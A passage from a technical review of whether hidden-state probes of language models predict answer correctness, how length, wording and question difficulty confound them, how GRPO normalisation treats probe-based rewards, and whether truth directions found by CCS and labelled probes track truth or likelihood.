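| Olympic medal winners | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text alone predicts success about as well as the hidden states do. The hidden-state probe transfers much better than the text classifier to other factual questions and even to simple arithmetic, so it must detect something about the model's own abilities that the classifier misses. But on GSM8K the probe is close to chance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that recalling facts and reasoning about numbers may rely on different internal signals, since probes did reasonably well on every dataset when they were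 trained and tested on the same one.

The probe seems to detect familiarity. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. Questions to which models replied "I don't know" usually scored very low, below questions they tried to answer and got wrong.

The models in this study always chose the most likely next token, so each model could give only one answer to a given question. A probe could therefore, in principle, predict correctness perfectly from the question alone. But reinforcement learning samples several different answers to the same question, and a probe that runs before they are generated cannot distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

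Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, obtained better results on mathematics by training on the type of problem they tested. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, their probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on the question's words and 0.61 for one based on its length. They also had difficulty ratings based on students' results on the same competition problems. Probes on the hidden states estimated difficulty for students (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) more accurately than they estimated how often the model would solve a problem (0.40 to 0.64). Difficulty for the model therefore differs from difficulty for people, and a baseline built on human ratings, as Bulut's partly is, won't fully account for it.

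The probe predicted success less well as the model reasoned for longer. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. They attribute the drop to changes in how the hidden states represent success. Consistent with this, a small neural network still reached an AUROC of 0.76 at high effort. But the word-based classifier also declined, from 0.68 to 0.58, which suggests that the remaining failures were harder to predict from the question.

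These probes are useful for deciding which model should answer a question. Lugoloobi and colleagues sent easy MATH problems to cheaper models and matched the accuracy of the strongest model at about 70% lower cost. A signal of difficulty suits this task because choosing a model requires comparing questions.

### Signals that grow during the answer

If probes measured only information in the prompt, their accuracy shouldn't improve while the model writes. In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) found that it does improve in diffusion language models. Unlike the models discussed so far, which write from left to right, these start with a block of blank tokens and fill them in over many steps, in this case 128. They trained probes at seven of these steps on two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B.

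On GSM8K, the AUROC rose from about 0.67–0.71 at the first step to 0.78–0.82 at the last. Gains on code and science questions were similar, at 0.08 to 0.11. On a task that required JSON output, the AUROC started at about 0.8 and rose by only 0.04.

The signal at the start of generation mostly reflects how difficult the question is. A probe on the prompt's last token in an ordinary model, Qwen-2.5-7B, predicted the diffusion models' success on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.69, about as well as the diffusion models' own first-step states did. Chiu and Liu also tried using a probe to select answers by starting five versions of each JSON answer, scoring them after the first step and completing the best one, but this did not improve accuracy (a 0.0% gain).

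The question stays the same during generation, so the later increase must come from the generation itself. This is better evidence that the probes detect something about the attempt than a high AUROC at the start. But Chiu and Liu trained and tested the probes with one answer per question, so λ is zero here too. A half-written solution can show more clearly than the prompt that a problem is hard, for example by containing more steps, and a probe could improve by detecting this. Selecting among several answers to the same question near the end of generation would show whether the added signal concerns the attempt. The published selection test used the first step, on the task where the signal grows least.

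Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compared answers to the same question. The model, Ouro-RLTT, runs its 48 layers four times for each token. It had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only answers that had not stated a conclusion by then. The probe's pooled AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens.

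On 1,164 further questions, confidence combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did, so question difficulty could explain much of the pooled result. But when Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. The exact rate is uncertain with so few pairs, but it is clearly above half.

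This may not contradict Bulut's finding. Kirin capped answers in the main tests at 448 tokens, so the first 48 tokens were at least a tenth of an answer, and wrong reasoning could already have begun. In a mathematics solution of several thousand tokens, the first 48 may only restate the problem. Kirin could not confirm the result on GSM8K, where the model got about 95% of its answers right, leaving few wrong ones to compare.

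The signal was also visible in the text, since a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question about as well as the probe did. Once several answers were complete and their level of agreement was known, the early probe did not measurably improve decisions about whether to withhold an answer.

Best-of-N experiments test whether a score for complete answers can distinguish between attempts at the same problem. A score that depended only on the question would be the same for every candidate, so choosing by it would be no better than choosing at random. SWIFT's large gains on MATH therefore show that a verifier that reads whole answers can detect something about the attempt, though that could be length or format rather than reasoning. LiLaVe's high pooled AUROC probably reflects question difficulty in part, which would help explain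 why it selected answers less well than that figure suggests.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four confidence scores on five models, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. For every model and score, confidence was again better at ranking questions by how often the model solved them than at ranking right answers above wrong ones to the same question. On GPT-OSS-20B, all four scores were close to chance at ranking answers to the same question.

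Zhou and colleagues found that information about difficulty appears early in an answer, while the weaker information about correctness is concentrated near the end. They used the early part to decide how many answers to sample and the final part to weight the votes. Compared with a plain vote over 256 answers, this raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54% and used 82.4% fewer tokens. Most of the benefit came from using fewer tokens, which depends on judging difficulty. The improvement from weighting the votes varied by model.

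### What GRPO does with difficulty

The effect on training follows from GRPO's formula. Suppose a probe's score for rollout i on question q is the sum of a part that depends only on the question and a part that varies between rollouts:

R_i = b(q) + s_i

The group's mean reward is b(q) + s̄, where s̄ is the average of the s_i. Subtracting the mean gives

R_i − mean(R) = s_i − s̄

so b(q) disappears. It doesn't affect the standard deviation either, because adding the same number to every score leaves their spread unchanged. However accurately the probe measures difficulty, the policy learns nothing from it.

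GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, so even tiny differences between rollouts on the same question can determine the update. Suppose four rollouts on an easy question score 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89, and four on a hard question score 0.21, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.19. The 0.70 gap between the questions could give the probe an excellent AUROC when the rollouts are pooled. But the advantages in both groups are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and they depend only on the differences of 0.01 within each group.

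Dividing by the standard deviation also removes any effect of difficulty on the size of these differences. This matters for logistic probes, whose outputs bunch together near 0 and 1. Raising the probe's internal score z from 0 to 0.1 increases its output by 0.025, but raising it from 4 to 4.1 adds only 0.0017. When the probe's outputs are close to 1 for all the rollouts, the rewards are therefore almost equal, as they should be. GRPO then enlarges those small differences until they count as much as those on a question where the outputs are near 0.5.

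How much of the resulting update concerns correctness depends on the within-problem AUROC. The following figures assume large groups with half the rollouts correct, and scores for right and wrong answers that follow bell curves of equal width:

| Within-problem AUROC | Average advantage of right answers minus that of wrong ones | Share of the variation in advantages explained by correctness |
|---|---|---|
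| 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.556 (Bulut's best early result after centring) | 0.20 | 1% |
| 0.74 (Kirin's logic task) | 0.83 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 1.34 | 45% |
| checker | 2.00 | 100% |

At 0.556, the advantages push towards right answers a tenth as strongly as with a checker, but they are just as large overall. If the rest of each advantage were random, training would need roughly 100 times as many rollouts to get an equally clear signal. At 0.74, it would need about six times as many, which could be practical where a checker is expensive.

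Several papers have analysed GRPO's division by the standard deviation. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, other things being equal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a reward as true quality plus noise and concludes that the division does harm when rewards are noisy and close together. In its experiments, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the answers when a learned reward model was used, but made little difference with reliable 0-or-1 rewards.

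Even with a perfect checker, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes which questions count most. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a small improvement on a question with pass rate p gets a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). The weight is 2 when the model solves the question half the time and about 10 when it solves it 99% of the time. Dr. GRPO omits the division and weights every question equally. With a probe as the reward, it would also keep score differences of 0.01 small, so groups with close scores would barely change the policy. It would not make the probe rank the rollouts more accurately.

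Subtracting one average for a whole batch of different questions would cause the opposite problem. With a batch average of 0.5, all four rollouts on the easy question above would get positive advantages and all four on the hard question would get negative ones, whether or not their answers were right. GRPO and RLFR prevent this by subtracting each group's own mean. Latent-GRPO avoids it by measuring distances only among rollouts on the same prompt.

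The score differences that remain after subtracting out difficulty can still do harm. Random errors tend to cancel over many rollouts, though they slow training. But if a probe consistently gives slightly higher scores to a certain length or wording, the subtraction doesn't remove that bias, and GRPO enlarges it along with the other differences.

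## How much of the signal is length and wording?

A probe that measured only the length and wording of an answer could predict correctness fairly well. To test for this, researchers compare probes with a text baseline, which predicts correctness from the written answer alone.

No text baseline can settle the question completely. A model's hidden states depend only on its weights and the text it has processed, so a good enough baseline could in principle recover anything they contain from the text. Each comparison therefore shows only whether a probe beats one particular baseline, and a better baseline might match the probe.

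### Eleven features of the text

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a text baseline. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each wrote 144,000 reasoning traces on 35,854 hard mathematics problems, usually four per problem. About 80% of the 4B model's traces and 83% of the 8B model's were correct.

The confidence probe is a small transformer with 15 to 17 million parameters, much larger than a logistic probe. It divides a trace into steps of at least 400 tokens, reads the hidden states of layers 23 and 24 at one token per step, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. The text baseline combines many small decision trees and uses eleven features, including how often the model verifies or backtracks (identified by cue words), where the final answer appears, and the number and average length of sentences.

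| Predictor | AUROC, 4B | AUROC, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| confidence probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| text baseline | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| logistic regression on the same text features | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| text features and the probe's score together | 0.815 | 0.813 |

The third decimal places in the last row come from adding the reported gains to the text baseline's scores.

The probe's lead of about 0.035 over the text baseline is too large to be chance, so the hidden states did help. But Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to require a lead of 0.05 to conclude that a probe used information in the hidden states, and the lead was smaller than that at both sizes. The threshold is arbitrary, but the text baseline gets nearly nine-tenths of the probe's improvement over chance from crude features such as sentence counts.

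Adding the text features to the probe's score raises the AUROC by less than 0.005, so the probe already captures almost everything useful in them. It might be detecting the same habits of style, or it might be detecting flawed reasoning directly. In the second case, the style features would be useful because they tend to accompany it.

The size of the lead is also uncertain. At 8B, replacing logistic regression with decision trees improved the text baseline by 0.035, about as much as the probe's lead, and a fine-tuned language model might do better still. But an indexing fault often made the probe read hidden states from earlier in the text than intended. For about half the traces, the state it used for the final step came from an earlier step, so a corrected probe might do better too.

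### Regressing out length

Another approach is to remove length from the hidden states and test what remains. Di Cicco did this in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), using 444 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote one program per task. A logistic probe on the hidden state at the prompt's last token predicted whether the program would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so some of the probe's success could have come from length.

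Regressing out length, also called residualisation, starts by fitting a straight line to each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state:

h_j ≈ a_j + b_j · n

Here h_j is the j-th number and n is the prompt's length in tokens. The next step subtracts the line's prediction and keeps the remainder, called the residual:

r_j = h_j − (a_j + b_j · n)

Di Cicco fitted the lines on the training tasks, applied them to the test tasks and trained a new probe on the residuals. The new probe's AUROC was 0.842, only 0.039 lower than before. This is good evidence that the original probe measured much more than prompt length.

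The procedure removes only linear effects. Suppose five prompts have 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens, and one number in the hidden state is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for these prompts. A straight line in length fits these values exactly, so the residuals are all zero. Another number is 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, the squared distance from 300 tokens in units of 100. Because these values are symmetric around 300 tokens, the best line is flat at 2, and the residuals are 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2. If the model solved only the tasks with 200, 300 and 400 tokens, a probe on these residuals would separate its successes from its failures perfectly, even though the residuals depend only on length.

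Di Cicco also tried to predict success from prompt length using three methods that can fit nonlinear relationships, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.657. Nonlinear effects of length alone therefore can't explain an AUROC of 0.842, but other properties of the task might. The tasks range from easy to hard, and regressing out length leaves most of that difference. The model also had to stop after 1,024 tokens, so the probe may have partly predicted which tasks needed more code than that.

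Subhnil and colleagues applied the same idea to their probe's output instead of its input. They converted each predicted probability p to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and regressed out trace length, problem difficulty, source dataset, answer length and whether the answer was a number. The AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.729 at 4B and from 0.809 to 0.722 at 8B, losing more than a quarter of its improvement over chance.

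Some of the signal lost in that drop may be valid. If longer traces contain more mistakes, a probe that detected mistakes would give them lower scores, and regressing out length would remove some of that signal. The remaining 0.72 or 0.73 is not purely a measure of correctness, since it could include nonlinear effects of the five variables or features they don't cover, such as how often the model backtracks.

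### The wording of the question

The advantage of hidden states over text also varies by model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B a set of 784 factual questions and trained probes on its hidden state just before it answered. The baselines used the question's word frequencies, length, subject and any year it mentioned, along with a label for how obscure or recent the fact was.

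Always predicting "not correct" would have been right 70.0% of the time. The best baseline reached 80.0% and the probe 82.4%, a gain of 2.4 points. The gain was 3.0 points on questions about facts from before the model's training cutoff, but on the obscure questions among these, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the best baseline. Accuracy varied by three to six points between test folds, so none of these differences between the probe and the best baseline is reliable. The probe also had a slight advantage because Kazei reported the best of 29 layers but chose among only four baselines.

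Llama 3.2 3B gave a very different result on two other sets of questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. Kazei drew samples in which half the answers were correct and measured each probe's gain over the best baseline:

| Model | Gain on PopQA | Gain on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 points | 9.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 points | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 points | 21.3 points |

Llama often declines to answer, and the labels counted refusals as not correct, so its probe might have been predicting refusals. Without the refusals, the gains were still 20.8 and 17.7 points. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than this Llama model. Kazei suggests that the cause might be Llama's training, which included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly. The models differ in many other ways, so this remains a guess.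 But the contrast is a reason not to generalise from the results of Subhnil and colleagues or Di Cicco, who tested only Qwen models.

Kazei and Di Cicco's probes read only the prompt. Their results show that hidden states can contain more than the obvious features of a question, but they don't show that hidden states help distinguish one answer from another.

### Word counts and early answers

Comparing answers to the same question is a more relevant test. On a logic task, Kirin's early probe scored the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs. A much simpler classifier, given the prompt and the same 48 tokens of reasoning, ranked 75% of them correctly. It used TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those that few other texts contain. On a set of 237 pairs that included these 73, the classifier ranked 76% correctly and the probe 71%.

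Both methods seem to pick up signs that the model is about to answer too soon. In 185 of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the other 52 pairs, close to chance. Almost all the conclusions came after the 48 tokens, so the probe detected a sign of an early answer before the answer appeared. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result. If the pattern holds up, a reward based on the probe would favour rollouts that take longer to conclude, whether or not they are right.

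On an earlier set of questions from the same task, the hidden-state probe's pooled AUROC was 0.118 higher than that of word frequencies. On the later set, the difference was 0.014 when both methods also had the question's features.

Kirin also used a probe to choose among four finished answers. On 39 questions with both right and wrong answers, the probe picked a right one 34 times, while random choice would average 23. A selector that didn't use hidden states picked a right one 35 times. It used the answer's length, a ratio based on length, whether the answer contained a final-answer line, and whether it had hit the token limit.

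Most of this success came from avoiding answers with no readable conclusion. In 26 of the 39 groups, avoiding such an answer was enough to guarantee a right choice. Kirin then resampled until all four answers to every question had a readable conclusion. On 32 questions, the probe chose correctly 27 times and the surface selector 24 times, compared with 20.7 expected by chance. The probe may have a real advantage, but a lead of three questions is too small to confirm it. These results support the earlier suspicion that some of the success of SWIFT and Latent-GRPO comes from favouring answers that finish properly.

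Length can even affect the correctness labels. In Kirin's first experiment on GSM8K, length features alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.687. The model could write at most 224 tokens, and about 61% of its answers counted as correct. With the limit doubled, 94% of the answers with a readable conclusion were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong in the first experiment had been cut off, so the length features were partly predicting which answers would fit within the limit.

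Length explains much less in another test, where probes ranked candidate answers from public datasets. Choosing the longest candidate found a best answer 26% of the time and choosing the shortest 23%, both below the 28% expected by chance. The best probe found one 64% of the time. But the datasets' creators made many of the wrong mathematics and coding candidates by altering correct answers, so the probe may have learned to spot the alterations.

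### Three kinds of failure

Final-answer labels treat all wrong answers alike, although some come much closer to being right than others. Subhnil and colleagues sorted the incorrect traces by whether the model could still have recovered. They cut each trace at its first steps and then at every second step, let the model continue from each cut 8 or 16 times, and recorded the share of continuations that reached the right answer. A cut counts as recoverable if this share is above 0.1 there or at any later cut:

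V*_t = the largest success rate at step t or later

For example, suppose the success rates at steps 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are 0.50, 0, 0.25, 0 and 0. V* is then 0.50, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0. The failing step is step 6, where V* first drops to 0.1 or below. Step 2 doesn't count, even though its success rate is 0, because the model could still succeed from step 4.

This gives three types of incorrect trace. In a *capability gap*, the model almost never succeeds, even starting from the bare problem. A *derailed trace* (called a PIT in the paper) is recoverable until one step ruins it. A *near miss* is recoverable at every cut, so another attempt could still succeed.

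The probe misses an incorrect trace if it gives it a probability of at least 0.5 of being correct:

| Type of failure | Share of failures, 4B | Missed, 4B | Share of failures, 8B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capability gap | 56% | 72% | 53% | 80% |
| derailed trace | 39% | 71% | 38% | 81% |
| near miss | 5% | 49% | 9% | 47% |

The high miss rates are partly due to the 0.5 cutoff. Because more than 80% of the 8B model's traces are correct, even a well-calibrated probe scores most traces above 0.5. The gap between the types is more interesting, because the probe gives higher scores to traces that could no longer be corrected than to those that still could.

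Surface features and difficulty account for much of this gap. The miss rate was 35 points higher for derailed traces than for near misses at 8B, and 22 points higher at 4B. After controlling for trace length, the position of the answer, problem difficulty and V* at the start, the gap fell to 12.5 points at 8B and 3.7 at 4B. The rest may arise because a derailed trace can proceed smoothly from its mistake to a firm conclusion, while a near miss may still look unsettled at the end. Nobody has tested this, and Subhnil and colleagues did not measure how often the text baseline misses each type of trace.

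At 8B, the confidence probe scores a random derailed trace above a random near miss 76% of the time. If this score were used as a reward, it would usually favour derailed traces over near misses in a group where every rollout is wrong, reinforcing the less promising attempts.

That order depends on the probe as well as the hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same states, using the success rates of continuations as the labels for incorrect traces, and it gave the derailed trace the higher score only 40% of the time. The two probes also differed in other design choices, so the labels may not be the only cause of the reversal.

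### Finding the failing step by length

If a probe could find the step that ruined a trace, training could penalise that step instead of the whole rollout. Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that uses only the number of steps, L:

predicted failing step = round(f × (L − 1))

The rule places the failing step a fixed fraction f of the way through a trace, with f chosen using other problems. For a 21-step trace and f = 0.75, it predicts step 15. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the failing step, so this one would be a hit if the failure came anywhere from step 13 to step 17. The rule works fairly well because failures tend to come late, typically 70% of the way through a trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model.

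| Probe | Probe's hit rate | Length rule's hit rate | Runs in which the probe won |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained on the failing step, 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% | 0 of 10 |
| the same, tested on a separate collection, 4B | 42.9% | 44.6% | 0 of 5 |
| trained on success rates, 8B | 42.9% | 50.3% | 0 of 5 |

The hit rate in the first row is the average of five of the ten runs. The other five, which used a different weighting in training, averaged 45.2%.

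Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one weighting, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 5.0. The hidden states may therefore contain a little information about the failing step beyond length. There could be more that the probes missed because the labels were noisy, since the success rates came from at most 16 continuations. When Subhnil and colleagues compared two sets of continuations for the same 815 derailed traces, the type of failure differed in 84 cases. The indexing fault also affected these probes.

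They also tried a geometric score, the distance between each step's hidden state and the states from correct traces on the same problem. Its AUROC for picking out the failing step was 0.55 or 0.56, while a step's position in the trace gave 0.63 to 0.74. This is evidence against the idea that hidden states move measurably away from those of correct solutions when reasoning goes wrong. However, Latent-GRPO measures distance only at the final token, where the result could be different.

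### How sums and averages favour a length

Some intrinsic rewards favour short or long answers because of their formula, whereas a probe has to learn such a preference from its training data. Suppose a model writes one answer of 10 tokens, each with probability 0.90, and another of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.95. The log probabilities add up to −1.05 for the short answer and −5.13 for the long one, so the sum favours the short answer. The average per token is −0.105 for the short answer and −0.051 for the long one, so the average favours the long answer.

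Averaging also rewards padding. If the model adds ten tokens with probability 0.99 to the short answer, its average improves from −0.105 to −0.058. The added text could restate the question and contribute nothing to the solution.

Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) had to correct a bias of this kind in VIGOR, their reward from *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*. VIGOR uses the gradient, which measures how the average negative log-probability of an answer's tokens changes with each of the model's parameters. It gives higher rewards to answers with a smaller gradient norm (the gradient's overall size), on the theory that they fit the current policy better.

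For an answer of T tokens, the gradient is the average of one contribution g_t per token:

g = (1/T) Σ_t g_t

If the contributions point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel. Their sum then grows roughly in proportion to √T, so their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. A longer answer gets a smaller gradient norm, and therefore a higher reward, even if it is no better. Wen and colleagues multiply by √T to cancel this effect:

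S = −√T · ‖g‖

Their measurements fit the expected pattern closely:

| Average length | Gradient norm | Norm multiplied by √T |
|---|---|---|
| 250 tokens | 180 | 2,850 |
| 500 tokens | 130 | 2,910 |
| 750 tokens | 105 | 2,880 |
| 1,000 tokens | 90 | 2,840 |

VIGOR then ranks the eight answers in each group by S and spaces their rewards evenly from −1 to +1. Ranking makes the √T correction especially important, because even a small bias towards length can change the order. When Wen and colleagues left it out, the answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. With it, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on three mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 69.8%, compared with 67.1% when a checker supplied the reward.

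The correction makes the measure roughly neutral to length across ordinary answers, but padding can still raise the reward. If a 500-token answer with a gradient norm of 130 gains 500 tokens that the model predicts with near certainty, such as a repetition of earlier text, the added tokens contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the average halves to 65. Multiplying by √1,000 gives about 2,060, well below the 2,840 of a typical 1,000-token answer, so the padded answer gets a higher reward. This follows from the formula, but Wen and colleagues did not observe it. Their training penalises drift from the original model, which may keep the policy from exploiting padding.

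The same arithmetic applies to hidden states averaged over all the tokens of an answer. Random variation cancels out more in a longer answer, so its average tends to lie closer to the typical position and would tend to score higher on a reward for closeness to a centroid. Latent-GRPO avoids this bias by using only the terminal token. The bias could be one reason Latent-GRPO's accuracy fell when Zhang and colleagues averaged over all the tokens instead.

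## Do truth directions follow truth, likelihood or sentence form?

Answers to mathematics problems differ in length, style and difficulty, and a probe can detect any of these instead of correctness. Short statements give researchers more control. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia" differ by one word, and only the first is true. If a linear probe separates many such true and false statements, researchers call its weight vector a truth direction, because statements whose hidden states lie further along it score as more likely to be true. But the direction might instead reflect how likely the text is, or the form of the sentence.

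### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to find a truth direction without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), pairs each yes-or-no question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one version is true, so a truth probe's probabilities for the two should add up to 1.

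CCS takes the hidden state of each version. From each "Yes" state it subtracts the average of all the "Yes" states, and it does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. It then fits a logistic probe p to minimise the sum of two losses:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Here x⁺ is the "Yes" version of a statement and x⁻ is the "No" version. The consistency loss is zero when their probabilities add up to 1. Without the confidence loss, the probe could meet this condition by giving every statement a probability of 0.5.

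| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The top two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but its loss doesn't determine which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the higher accuracy. They also describe a way to identify the "yes" group without labels, but only in principle.

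Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models reached 67.2% when they chose the more probable answer, after an adjustment that made them pick each answer equally often. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the hidden states contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

Burns and colleagues hoped that CCS would work even when a model's output was false. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But they saw similar behaviour when the earlier questions had correct answers, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than from the wrong answers in it.

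### Prominent features in place of knowledge

The argument for CCS assumes that few features other than truth flip between a statement and its negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can make any yes-or-no property of the question flip in this way. Let h be 1 if the question mentions cats and 0 otherwise, and suppose that p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The losses are then

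L_consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

L_confidence = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

because h is always 0 or 1. This probe has a perfect loss, and it answers "yes" to exactly the questions that mention cats.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features CCS finds in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

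In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". CCS then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may only have detected whether the final label matched the word Alice used. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and ended with "I think it is" and a label. This made a label that agreed with Alice the more likely text, so the experiment doesn't show whether CCS tracked her opinion or likelihood.

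A third experiment avoided the matching words. In the example answers, Alice named the topic of each text correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always mislabelled because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies but performed well on other topics.

Logistic regression trained with labels worked well throughout, so the correct answers could still be recovered from the hidden states. CCS missed them because something else was more prominent. Consistent with this, CCS gives much the same answers as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation and ignores the consistency rule. In tests by Burns and colleagues, a PCA version was only 1.1 points less accurate than CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly explains that subtracting the averages removes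 the most prominent difference between the paired prompts, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

### True text and likely text

Labels remove much of this ambiguity, but true statements often differ from false ones in other ways too. In particular, they are usually more likely as text. *The Geometry of Truth* measured how strongly truth correlates with the log probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to a statement:

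| Statements | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| Spanish words and their English meanings | 0.95 |
| cities and their countries | 0.85 |
| cities, with "not" | −0.63 |
| Spanish words, with "not" | −0.89 |

Negation reverses the correlation between truth and likelihood because the model still assigns high probability to familiar pairs. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. Negated statements can therefore show whether a probe follows truth or likelihood.

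Marks and Tegmark also built a dataset of 10,000 texts that state no facts. Each ends in the token that a Llama model ranked either most likely or 100th most likely to come next. Probes trained to distinguish these endings were accurate on the Spanish translations, where likelihood and truth nearly coincide, but did worse than chance on datasets where the two conflict. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred much better. For example, on the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained on statements comparing the size of two numbers classified more than 95% of the translations correctly.

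This is good evidence that the hidden states contain information about truth beyond likelihood, at least for simple facts. But what a probe learns also depends on its training statements. Adding negated statements about cities to the affirmative ones raised accuracy mainly on other negated statements, so a probe trained only on affirmative sentences had probably learned, in part, which words go together.

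### Shifting hidden states along a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses these directions by changing the hidden states and observing the effect. They compared the directions from logistic regression with those from mass-mean probes, where the direction θ is the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements.

When the test data resemble the training data, Marks and Tegmark correct the mass-mean probe for other features that vary along with truth:

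p = σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ h)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how the numbers in the hidden state vary together among statements with the same label. Suppose θ = (2, 0) and Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The corrected weights are then (2, −2), so the probe subtracts the second number, much as the logistic probe did in the earlier toy case, and this can improve classification. But the average difference between true and false statements is still (2, 0), so this is the vector to add to make a false statement's hidden state resemble a true one's.

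In the experiment, the model read two labelled examples and then a new statement about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:". Marks and Tegmark added the direction to selected hidden states near the end of false statements, or subtracted it for true ones. They measured the model's verdict as D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", and calculated how far the change moved it:

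effect = (D_false, shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

If D averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the shift raises the average for false ones to 0.3, the effect is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the shift makes the model treat false statements as true, with the same confidence it normally has for true ones.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
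|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| cities | mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| cities, with and without "not" | logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| cities, with and without "not" | mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| cities, with and without "not" | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| likely and unlikely text | logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
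| likely and unlikely text | mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

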